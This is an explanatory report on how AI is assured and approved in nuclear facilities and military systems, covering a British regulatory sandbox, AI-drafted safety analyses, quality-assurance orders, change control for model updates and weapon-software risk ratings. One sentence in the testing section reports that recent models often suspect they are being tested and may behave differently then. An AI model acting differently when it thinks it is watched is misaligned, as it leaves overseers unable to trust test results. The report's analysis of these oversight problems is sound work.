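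The regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job. Where AI is worth using, they suggest placing simple equipment beside it, such as the pressure switch, so that unknown failures cause no harm. They accept that AI can also reduce risk. A robot that replaces people at a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material) might occasionally damage the cabinet, but it would spare workers a radiation dose. For some uses, however, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

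### The British sandbox

Britain has tried similar reasoning on real proposals. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project that ended in March 2026. Participants built mock assurance cases, similar to parts of a safety case, to argue that the system's requirements were well enough defined, that the system met them at first, and that it would continue to meet them.

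The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees safety in Britain's military nuclear programme, took part in a case on weld inspection. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to examine X-ray-like images of welds for defects that could let radioactive material leak. One model would separate images that show defects from those that don't, and another would identify which defects need action. A qualified radiographer would check only a sample of the images the AI had cleared.

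The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, at a 95% confidence level. A system could meet this target and still miss up to one such defect in ten. Sampling would catch only some of those, and the companies rely on other layers of protection for the rest. The developers also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests probably could not measure false alarms on sound welds.

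The other case, on radioactive waste, came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites. One proposed system would use video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is, and advise an operator how full to make a waste container. The preliminary goal is to judge at least two of every three drops correctly. A second system would identify waste items by sight, a job that people now do without sending any item to the wrong place. The AI detects about 80% of the items, and a separate gamma detector with no AI checks the radioactivity of only those items. The detector resembles the pressure switch, but it may do nothing about the items the AI missed.

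The Office for Nuclear Regulation found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing British regulation. This finding is modest because it rested on limited information, it is not a formal regulatory position, and the project's stated aim was to speed up the use of AI. A separate team will assess any real application. The project covered only models that perform a single task and stop learning after training, so it offers little evidence about language models or AI agents.

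Several problems remained unsolved. Engineers cannot always define an AI system's behaviour fully in advance, which makes it hard to write complete requirements or recognise a failure. Serious weld defects are rare, so developers may lack real examples and have to use artificial ones. Nobody has settled how large a change to the data or the model should trigger new validation. Suppliers may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property, although the site operator remains legally responsible. Staff may also lose the skills they would need if the AI became unavailable.

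Separate research commissioned by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, also published in April 2026, found no suitable way so far to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but found that many uses are possible when conventional technology works alongside the AI. The regulator added that it now sees signs that good system design may allow an adequate safety demonstration for some applications. The evidence favours designing the ventilation adviser so that nobody's safety depends on its advice being good.

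### AI that drafts the safety documents

AI can also help write the analysis itself. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Idaho National Laboratory, an Energy Department site that specialises in reactors. They used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. The chapter was a general description of DOME, a test building for small reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. The tool searched the project's engineering documents for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, which wrote the text.

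To evaluate the tool, the team first had two newer chatbots write the same section on major structures, and scored all three versions from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, technical meaning, completeness and citation. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 on every criterion. The team then varied the search settings one at a time. Very long passages led to repetition, and a low relevance threshold introduced features that are common in nuclear plants but not clearly supported by the source documents. Finally, nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter.

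The errors were of several kinds:

- **Wrong numbers.** The source document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the draft gave 10,500.
- **Features of other reactors.** The draft included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, neither of which the design relied on. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although DOME can host at most 20.
- **Missing facts.** The draft had few numerical values and left out some critical details of the facility.
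- **Poor editing.** It repeated itself, described what a section ought to contain, and included fragments of conversation between the AI agents that had written it.

The leakage figure is more dangerous than a stray conversation, which a reviewer will notice immediately. The figure looks plausible, and a reviewer might find the mistake only by checking the source. If it ended up in the approved limits, staff could pass a building that leaked almost twice as much as its designers intended.

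The analysts estimated that the draft could save about half the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed the work with and without AI, and no published document in the same new format was available for comparison. The study also tested only a general description, which is easier to write than an analysis of accidents. The drafting model was almost two years old, and the newer chatbots did better on the section that all three wrote, so its errors are a poor guide to what newer models would produce.

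In a second trial, Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian had produced 208 pages in one day and that a team of people would typically need four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reported that an expert reviewer considered the result comparable to a first draft.

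Gordian had trouble distinguishing safety limits, which a value must not cross, from operating ranges, where it normally stays. A similar mistake in the plutonium building would be to include the safety limit of 25 pascals in the normal range of 40 to 60. Operators might then let the pressure difference drift down to 25, leaving no margin. The opposite mistake, treating the normal range as a safety limit, would force them to stop work for harmless variations, and they might learn to ignore the limit.

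The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to this kind of drafting in a 2025 report, *Fission for Algorithms*. It argued that engineers and regulators find out whether a plant is safe by working through the licensing process, and that the documents are only the result. Producing the documents faster could therefore cut out some of the thinking. It also warned that language models make errors that are easy to overlook and can have serious consequences in a nuclear plant.

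The developers have not answered AI Now point by point, but the department has defended the method, saying that experts design the work, AI speeds it up and experts validate the result. Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that specialists would spend less time writing first drafts and more time refining and reviewing them. The spokesperson attributed gaps in Gordian's output to incomplete source documents and described Gordian's ability to find missing or inconsistent information as an advantage.

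AI Now's objection has less force against the Everstar trial, because experts had already analysed the reactor and the software mainly reformatted their work. It is stronger where AI writes the first account of what could go wrong. A reviewer can check every sentence of that draft and still miss an accident it leaves out. Human authors miss accidents too, but they learn about the plant as they write. Expert review can replace some of that learning only if reviewers have enough time, and careful checking will use up part of the weeks that the AI saves.

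### Lighter rules for new reactors

While these trials were under way, the department was shortening its own requirements. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. Officials rewrote the department's internal orders to help meet the deadline, and shared the new versions with the companies before the public knew of them. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the rewrite cut about 750 pages, roughly two-thirds of the total. The department released the new orders a month after that report (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026).

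The new orders no longer require operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, a stricter standard than staying under the legal limit. They also reduce record-keeping and raise the dose that triggers an official accident investigation. One 23-page order replaced seven security directives that totalled more than 500 pages. The department also dropped the requirement to designate an engineer who understands each critical safety system. If a reactor used an AI adviser, that engineer would be well placed to notice if the AI's advice was slowly weakening a safeguard.

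The approval procedure is shorter as well. Under the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the company and the department negotiate which requirements apply, and the department has dropped some steps that used to come before the preliminary safety analysis. The department encourages independent design reviews but does not require them. Its Office of Nuclear Energy, which exists to promote nuclear power, approves the safety analysis and must decide within 14 days on requests for exemptions from the new procedure.

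The department told NPR that removing unnecessary rules would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety", and that the system engineer requirement was an unnecessary burden. Kathryn Huff, who headed the Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, agrees that the principle on radiation doses should be reexamined, but wanted a public discussion of the looser environmental rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists fears that the rush has weakened the checks on these reactors. The department later announced that it had met the July target, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably’*. Meeting the target does not show whether the reactors are safe, which will take years of operation to judge.

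The lighter orders apply only to facilities that the Office of Nuclear Energy authorises, including test reactors, fuel factories and recycling plants, some of them possibly on Pentagon land. One of these orders, the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2025), replaces the general order on facility safety at these sites. A plutonium building under the department's weapons programme stays under the older orders. The Idaho team plans to use AI drafting first at LOTUS, another reactor test site, so AI drafting may well be used at facilities under the lighter orders.

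Part 830 itself remains in force for both groups. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) sets expiry dates for many other regulations but not for Part 830, partly because the system of financial protection for nuclear accidents depends on it. The department must give public notice and take comments before it changes a regulation, but it can change its orders internally. It could therefore shorten the detailed orders for weapons sites in the same way, although a new plutonium building would still need an approved safety analysis before it opened.

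## Quality assurance, testing and change control for software

An approved safety analysis protects people only while the building still matches it. Energy Department contractors use two sets of rules, quality assurance and change control, to maintain that match. Quality assurance requires planned checks that equipment and work meet their requirements, and change control determines who must agree before anyone alters them. Both work best when engineers can write down what a piece of equipment should do and it keeps doing the same thing until somebody replaces it, but AI models often meet neither condition.

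The main text on quality is the Department of Energy's Order 414.1F, *Quality Assurance* (2026), which took effect on 5 August 2026. The order does not mention AI. It covers all work by or for the department except activities the NRC regulates. The navy's reactor programme applies its own equivalent.

### The ten criteria

The department's order requires each contractor to run a quality programme that meets ten criteria. Part 830 sets almost the same ten for nuclear facilities, so rewriting the order alone would not remove them there. The examples below apply the criteria to the ventilation adviser in the plutonium building.

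| Criterion | What the contractor must do | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme | Set out who manages, performs and assesses the work | Name the person who may install a new version |
| 2. Training | Train staff and keep their skills current | Teach operators when the advice tends to be wrong |
| 3. Quality improvement | Find problems, correct them and prevent a repeat | Trace each bad recommendation to its cause |
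| 4. Documents and records | Write, approve and keep them | Record which version ran on which day |
| 5. Work processes | Follow approved instructions and calibrate monitoring equipment | Calibrate the gauges that feed the adviser |
| 6. Design | Use sound engineering, and have other people verify the result | Ask engineers outside the design team to check it |
| 7. Procurement | Choose suppliers by stated criteria and keep checking them | Examine how the supplier builds and tests its models |
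| 8. Inspection and acceptance testing | Test against criteria set in advance | Run the adviser on recorded fan failures |
| 9. Management assessment | Have managers look for problems in their own processes | Ask whether a tight schedule is cutting tests short |
| 10. Independent assessment | Use qualified assessors who are free from line management | Bring in a separate team to review the programme |

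The graded approach applies to all ten requirements. A contractor might audit the supplier of the ventilation advice software in person but spend five minutes checking a program for booking meeting rooms. The contractor must document its reasons and may not use grading to cancel a requirement.

### Approval after 30 days of silence

A contractor submits a summary of its quality programme to the Department of Energy for approval. If officials neither approve nor reject it within 30 days of acknowledging receipt, the programme counts as approved. A busy office might therefore gain time by acknowledging the summary late. The previous order, 414.1E, *Quality Assurance* (2024), gave officials 90 days.

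The rule prevents an unanswered letter from holding up work. But the same document explains which work the contractor intends to check less strictly, and this could include its AI software. An office without a software specialist could let a poor explanation through by running out of time to review it.

Part 830 still gives the department 90 days to review a nuclear facility's quality programme. Where a regulation is stricter than the order, contractors must follow the regulation, so the 30-day rule probably matters most at other sites, such as accelerators. A lack of response counts as approval only for the quality programme, and the department must still explicitly approve a new building's safety analysis.

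### From all software to safety software

The software quality part of Order 414.1E applied to all software, with the depth of the checks depending on the risk. The corresponding part of Order 414.1F applies only to safety software. Several other requirements also changed between the two orders.

| | 414.1E (December 2024) | 414.1F (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the software rules | All software | Safety software |
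| Software the contractor must track | At least software important to the mission or related to nuclear safety | Safety software |
| Silence counts as approval after | 90 days | 30 days |
| Contractor reviews its programme | Every year | As needed |
| Preferred standard for nuclear facilities | NQA-1, an American nuclear quality standard | None |
| Counterfeit parts and software | Detailed rules on prevention | A purchasing clause on reporting items that fail requirements |
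| Reviews by the department's independent inspectors | Required | Not mentioned |

Separate oversight orders may still require the inspectors' reviews. The inspectors' software checklist, the Department of Energy's *Software Quality Assurance* (2026), was written for 414.1E and came out six months before 414.1E was replaced.

The broad rule lasted less than 20 months. The Department of Energy's Order 414.1D, *Quality Assurance* (2011), had also set special requirements for nuclear safety software. According to McKeown's *DOE O 414.1E Revision*, a departmental comparison of the two orders, 414.1D contained 32 definitions, including one of safety software, and 414.1E kept only five.

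Some contractors thought the older order, 414.1D, already covered all software. EFCOG's *Better Application of DOE O 414 to All Software* (2021), from an association of the department's contractors, pointed out that the order applied to all work and counted software development as work. It added that grading cannot reduce a criterion to zero. The same argument can be made under 414.1F, whose ten criteria also apply to all work, but it is weaker. The new order does not define work, and it drops a sentence from 414.1E that treated software as an "item", the criteria's term for things contractors buy, test and control.

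The narrower rules also take effect at different times at different laboratories, because cancelling an order does not alter a contract that already includes it. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has had 414.1F in its contract since 18 August 2026, according to its *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. A laboratory whose contract still lists 414.1E must keep applying the software rules to everything.

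### An adviser that no analysis mentions

Under 414.1F, software is safety software if an approved safety analysis or hazard analysis cites it. Accelerators need no documented safety analysis, but the definition can still include AI at an accelerator because a laboratory's own directorate can approve a hazard analysis. The responsible organisation "should" add other software as it sees fit.

Suppose the department approved the plutonium building's safety analysis, which describes fans, filters and operators, in 2021. In 2026, maintenance planners start asking a general-purpose chatbot which filters to replace first. No analysis cites the chatbot, so it is not safety software unless the contractor decides to treat it as such. Otherwise, the contractor does not have to put it in the safety software inventory or apply a software engineering standard to it. But if the chatbot keeps ranking a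 worn filter last, particles from a later spill could escape through the exhaust.

The definition also gives contractors a reason to write less, because the order says "cites", which is broader than "relies on". A careful contractor might list the ways the ventilation adviser could fail and show that the building stays safe even if its advice is always wrong. On a literal reading, the adviser then counts as safety software because the contractor has cited it. Another contractor could avoid the software rules by leaving the adviser out. Grading can keep the added burden small, but it is odd to impose it on the more careful contractor.

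The Department of Energy's *Safety Software Guide* (2005), written for a predecessor of these orders, defined safety software more by its function than 414.1F does. It included software used to analyse or design nuclear facilities, as well as software that helps to control a hazard through a safety programme. A tool that drafts safety analyses could plausibly have qualified. Under 414.1F, such a tool qualifies only if an analysis cites it, and authors have less reason to cite a drafting tool than the equipment they are describing, such as fans.

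Part 830 applies its quality criteria to any activity that may affect nuclear safety, so the contractor should still test the chatbot and train its users. But somebody must first notice that planners are using it for filters. The tracking rule in 414.1E made noticing this use more likely, because it required a list of software important to the mission, whether or not an analysis cited that software.

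A good argument for the narrower scope is that a large laboratory runs many ordinary programs, and engineers who have to document spreadsheets have less time for the software that controls a fan. A definition based on the decisions that software influences would also have excluded most spreadsheets, while still covering the chatbot.

### What a learned model does to each check

The quality criteria rely on **written requirements** being set first. An engineer can specify the pressure switch in one sentence: start the standby fan when the pressure difference falls to 25 pascals. The adviser learned most of its behaviour from examples, and "recommend a suitable fan speed" is too vague to test. The contractor can still set limits that rule out some bad advice, though they do not define good advice. For example, it could require the adviser never to recommend a setting expected to bring the difference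 below 35 pascals, to answer within five seconds, and to give no advice when two gauges disagree.

For **design verification**, people who did not produce the design must check it. In ordinary software, they can find the line of code that compares the pressure with 25. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on the combined effect of millions or billions of learned numbers. Reviewers can instead check whether the training data includes fires, failed fans and broken gauges, and read any conventional code around the model. That code is the best place for the 35-pascal limit because it can block a forbidden recommendation whatever the model produces.

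Acceptance tests can show far more easily that an adviser is usually right than that it is almost never dangerously wrong. Suppose the contractor wants 95% confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous recommendations is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% only after about 30,000 tests. If one test reveals a dangerous recommendation, the contractor needs about 47,000 tests in total.

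Even 30,000 tests without a failure are useful only if they resemble real use. Most recordings from the building will be of quiet days, but the adviser matters most during a fire or when several gauges fail at once. Engineers can simulate those events, but the simulation may be wrong about the same situations as the model. The result also applies only to the version they tested.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

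**Supplier evaluation** is simplest when the supplier makes the whole product. A contractor can visit a fan factory, watch the tests and return a year later. But the company that sells the adviser may have adapted a general model from a much larger developer. Order 414.1F requires the contractor to pass its requirements down to suppliers at every level, but a ventilation contract for one building gives it little influence over a large AI developer. If a supplier withholds evidence, as happened in the British sandbox, the contractor should either choose another product or ensure that nothing in the building depends on the model being right.

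**Configuration control** means knowing exactly what is installed and preventing unauthorised changes. A version number may be enough to identify the program inside a pressure switch, but an adviser built on a language model can also behave differently when someone edits its standing instructions, adds a document to its search library or connects it to another tool, so the contractor needs a record of all these parts. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it overnight without changing its name.

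A fixed copy on the contractor's own computers avoids that problem, but its advice can still get worse. If staff install filters that resist the airflow more strongly, the software may keep recommending speeds that suited the old filters. Checking version numbers wouldn't reveal this, because the software hasn't changed, but regularly testing its advice against measured pressures would.

### The unreviewed safety question

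Contractors alter nuclear buildings all the time, and the department would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every new light fitting. Part 830 lets a contractor make a change on its own authority unless the change involves an "unreviewed safety question". The regulation, which FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces, requires a check for four things:

- a temporary or permanent change to the facility as the safety analysis describes it
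- a similar change to the procedures
- a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe
- a possible inadequacy in the analysis itself

The contractor may not use the graded approach here, so even a small change in a low-hazard building gets the same test. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), which is not binding, divides the test into two stages. In the first, screening, staff compare the proposal with the text of the safety analysis and set aside changes that don't affect it. In the second, they answer six questions about the rest:

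1. Could the change make an accident in the analysis more likely?
2. Could it make the consequences of such an accident worse?
3. Could it make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more likely?
4. Could it make the consequences of such a malfunction worse?
5. Could it create a type of accident that the analysis does not cover?
6. Could it create a new type of malfunction in equipment important to safety?

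If the answer to any of the questions is "yes", the contractor must get the department's approval before acting. The questions determine who may approve a change, and engineers judge separately whether it is safe. A safe change can still need the department's approval because it goes beyond what officials have reviewed.

For the first four questions, only a discernible increase counts. Many safety analyses place accidents in broad categories of likelihood, such as "anticipated" or "unlikely", and a move to a more likely category is clearly discernible. Smaller increases count if they are obvious to an engineer. This threshold keeps staff from arguing over trivial effects, but it suits equipment that changes every few years better than software that changes every month. Twelve monthly updates could make an AI adviser much worse even if each looked harmless compared with the previous version.

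The 2020 revision of Part 830 ended the Department of Energy's approval of annual updates to safety analyses. Commenters noted that more would then depend on the department's ability to assess cumulative changes. The revision also removed "margin of safety" from the definition of an unreviewed safety question. The department replied that the margin criterion was vague and did not lead to positive findings on its own, and it promised to consider more guidance on cumulative changes. For AI, a contractor can reduce the problem of cumulative changes by testing each new version against both the version the department originally accepted and the latest one.

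### When a supplier updates the model

Suppose the department has approved the plutonium building with the ventilation adviser in it. The safety analysis describes the adviser as software that recommends fan settings, assumes that any of its advice may be wrong, and relies on the separate pressure switch. The supplier then offers version 2, which has a new neural network but the same screen and data.

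Someone who reads the analysis literally could screen out version 2, because the building still has software that recommends fan settings. The contractor would then install the update without answering the six questions. The contractor could also leave it out of its annual summary to the department, since the summary doesn't have to include screened-out changes.

The guide supports a stricter reading. Equipment counts as changed if its design, its function or how it performs that function changes, and a new network changes how the adviser works. Staff should not ignore a part merely because the analysis doesn't describe it in detail. The guide's example is a drinking-water pipe rerouted above the control centre for safety motors. The pipe has no safety function, but a leak could disable the motors. Version 2 is also not routine maintenance, which covers identical replacements. Staff should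 therefore assess the update using the six questions.

The contractor tests version 2 and finds that it saves electricity by running the fans more slowly. The pressure difference now averages 32 pascals instead of 50. It falls to 25 about once a week instead of about once a year, and each time, the switch starts the standby fan. The analysis already assumed bad advice, so a leak would be no worse than before. But the standby fan now starts about fifty times as often, and the guide lists more frequent operation as something that can make safety equipment less reliable. If the analysis assumed only a few starts a year, the answer to question 3 is probably yes.

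The contractor might try to solve this by adding an automatic limit that keeps the pressure higher. If the safety analysis would have to rely on the new limit, the change is still an unreviewed safety question under the guide, and the department has to judge whether the limit is good enough. The contractor could also reject version 2 and keep version 1.

Other updates would lead to different results.

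| Change in version 2 | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on the screen, same model | Staff can set it aside at screening |
| New model, with fans and pressures behaving as before | Six "no" answers, so the contractor can install it |
| The adviser can set the fans itself | The department must approve, because new types of malfunction become possible |
| The analysis relies on the adviser's early warnings, and version 2 misses more of them | The department must approve, because an accident becomes more likely |

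The guide recommends that one qualified person prepare the answers and another review them. Both should know the building and its safety analysis. For an AI update, at least one of them also needs to understand how a learned model can fail. Otherwise, they may assess version 2 the same way they would assess a newer type of switch.

The procedure depends on the contractor hearing about the update in time. If the supplier changes the model remotely and the contractor finds out two weeks later, the building may no longer match its analysis. The guide treats this the same way as finding two pumps where the analysis lists three. If the analysis may be inadequate, the contractor must make the building safe, notify the department and work out whether there is an unreviewed safety question. Making the building safe could mean disconnecting the adviser and running the fans at a fixed speed. The contractor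 must also send the department an evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

NSPM-11's rule against unapproved material changes by suppliers should prevent most unexpected changes, but a supplier may not regard a small retraining as material. A contract for software used in a hazardous building should require the supplier to report every change and let the contractor decide which ones matter.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

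Part 830 sets no deadline for installing an update. Version 2 of the adviser cannot be installed until the contractor has answered the six questions and, if necessary, the department has approved it. Under Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon, the newest models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Testing, purchasing, security checks and installation must all fit within those 30 days.

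Computers can run 30,000 tests in a day, but judging the answers takes longer if no simple rule separates good advice from bad. Experts who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours, or about four weeks for a team of six. They would also need time to write realistic cases beforehand and to watch afterwards how operators respond to the advice. The team could easily spend the whole month on one model and then have to repeat the work for the next.

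The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill included a rapid deployment framework. If Congress enacts one, rapid deployment will have a statutory basis, as the assessment of AI models already does under section 1533.

The main plans for testing military AI before deployment, in section 1533 and NSPM-11, rely on shared methods. These would save work, because one office could measure how well a model reads tables or follows instructions and every base could use the result. But they cannot show that a model is safe in a particular ammunition store. According to the Energy Department's guide, the result of its change test at one facility generally does not apply to another, because the answers depend on each facility's equipment and the assumptions in its safety analysis.

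The Pentagon could keep its 30-day target for office work and let hazardous sites stay on an older version until they finish their own tests. The delay may leave those sites without a security patch. A site that has made sure nothing depends on its AI adviser can switch it off while testing the new version.

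## Rating risk and approving weapons in the armed forces

The Energy Department's safety rules start from a building, but the armed forces move their equipment between bases, ships and battlefields, so they rate the hazards of each system and have an official accept the remaining risk. They use MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard that applies to a supplier when a contract cites it. The current edition, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence buyers, dates its latest version to 27 September 2023.

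### Severity, probability and the matrix

Suppose the army buys an armoured vehicle with a gun turret that the crew operates from inside. The turret turns fast enough to crush somebody climbing through the hatch. Engineers first rate how bad that mishap would be. The money thresholds here come from the 2012 text, under which environmental damage also counts.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
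|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

They then estimate how likely the mishap is during the life of one vehicle. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix suggests numbers for them. Severity and probability together give the risk level.

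| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

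If the turret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, the probability is remote and the severity is catastrophic, so the risk is rated serious. The engineers might add a switch that cuts the turret's power whenever the hatch is open. If that brings the chance down to 1 in 5 million, the rating drops to medium. A risk of death can't be rated lower than medium unless the engineers eliminate the hazard.

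The bands are so wide that a 1 in 2,000 chance of death and a 1 in 900,000 chance are both "remote". An army with 2,000 vehicles should expect about one death in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. The standard therefore also describes each probability level for a whole fleet, and an official who sees only the rating for one vehicle should ask how many the army is buying.

The standard also ranks ways to reduce a risk, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Projects should avoid relying on the last group alone where the outcome could be catastrophic or critical. Having a person check an AI system's output is a procedure, so it belongs to that group.

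### Who accepts the remaining risk

An official must accept each remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Pentagon acquisition rules assign the decision by risk level. A programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive, the most senior buying official in the service. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree. If engineers later find that a risk is greater than they thought, the official responsible for that level of risk must accept it again.

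This arrangement stops a junior manager from quietly accepting a high risk, but all three officials work on the buying side and answer for cost and schedule as well as safety. The soldiers who will sit under the turret take part only through their representative.

A new command could change who these officials are. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners were to discuss purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December and have the command working by 1 October 2027. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A command that buys its own weapons might also accept their risks, and its main purpose would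 be to field them quickly.

### Rating software by what it controls

Software doesn't wear out like a turret motor. A fault in the code produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions occur, so the chance of failure depends on how often those conditions arise. Most military software, like the ventilation adviser, also has no record of use elsewhere. For these reasons, 882E requires projects to rate software by severity and how much control it has, rather than by severity and probability alone.

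Developers can measure an AI model's error rate on thousands of test images, but that rate describes only those images, and the danger depends on where the army uses the model. Suppose a model correctly flags 98% of enemy armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of all others. In an area where 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile, it flags 49 of them and 19 harmless ones, so 28% of its flags are wrong. In a town where only 5 of every 1,000 are hostile, it flags about 5 hostile vehicles and 20 harmless ones, so about 80% of its flags are wrong. Snow, new camouflage or a deliberate trick could make the result worse. Error rates are useful evidence for deciding where to use the model, but an engineer could not put a single rate into the risk matrix and expect it to hold everywhere.

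The standard instead gives each software function a control category. The category and severity together set a criticality index from 1 (the strictest) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
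| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or device must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs safety-related decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor gives safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

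The index determines how much checking the project must do. Software at index 5 needs no safety checks. Index 4 requires safety-specific tests. Index 3 requires more thorough tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

If a project skips any of the checks, the unfinished work counts as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The project does not automatically have to stop, but the programme manager must either pay for the missing checks or ask the right official to accept the risk. The standard thus avoids inventing a failure probability for software, while ensuring that somebody senior learns when evidence about dangerous software is missing.

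882E predates the widespread use of learned models in weapons. According to slides published in 2024 by the industry association NDIA, a technical group had found 62 gaps in 882E, and the Air Force would prepare a successor, 882F, if the services recommended one. In the meantime, local rules add some detail. In May 2026, for example, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a mandatory safety supplement for one of its test centres, with extra guidance on software.

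### The same model, rated twice

Suppose the army adds a target-recognition model to the armoured vehicle. The model draws a box around any vehicle in the camera images that it classifies as hostile and gives a confidence score. The mishap to prevent is the gun destroying a friendly or civilian vehicle. People would die, so the severity is catastrophic however the army uses the model.

In the advisory version, the gunner decides whether to shoot and pulls the trigger. The model informs a critical decision, which points to category 3, but only if there are several independent safeguards. These could be a separate sight, a map of friendly units and a radio signal that identifies friendly vehicles. With these safeguards, the index is 2.

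In the firing version, the army connects the same model to the trigger. If the gun can fire before anyone can intervene, the software is in category 1 and the index is 1. Giving the gunner a stop button and five seconds to use it might move the software to category 2, but the index would stay at 1 because the outcome could still be catastrophic.

| | The model advises | The model fires |
|---|---|---|
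| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | 3 | 1, or 2 with time to intervene |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Checks | Requirements, architecture, design and thorough safety tests | The same, plus the code |
| Risk level if the project leaves checks undone | Serious | High |
| Who may accept that risk | Programme executive officer | Acquisition executive |

The ratings require nearly the same checks. The firing version adds only a code analysis, which reveals little about a neural network. Extra tests on unfamiliar terrain and a separate device that blocks fire towards known friendly positions would be more useful.

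The rating of the advisory version is easier to dispute. A project manager who wants to save money could call the model only "influential", arguing that it gives information and that a gunner who does nothing causes no accident. That would put the model in category 4, lower the index to 3 and remove the need for design analysis. The argument fails if gunners shoot because of the box on the screen.

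### When the reviewer almost always agrees

The advisory version gets a lower risk rating because the gunner and the other safeguards can catch the model's mistakes. Suppose that, in one area, 20 of every 1,000 recommendations to fire are wrong, and gunners reject 1 in every 1,000. Even if that rejection is correct, 19 of the 20 mistakes get past the gunners. Their review removes at most 5% of the danger, and the system behaves almost as if the model were firing on its own.

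A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the gunners are careless. If only 1 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong, rejecting 1 in 1,000 could mean that they caught every mistake. Judging the gunners by their rejection rate requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong, which nobody knows during a battle.

A project can test how reliably gunners catch mistakes by planting known ones in exercises and counting how many the gunners reject. If they reject 29 in a row, the army can be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten mistakes of that kind. The exercise has to reproduce the real workload, because a gunner who does well with two minutes per target may not do well with five seconds. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same concern from a hearing in Washington.

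Gunners also need information that does not come from the model, such as the view through a separate sight or the radio signal from friendly vehicles. A gunner who sees only the model's cropped image and confidence score has no independent basis for disagreeing with it.

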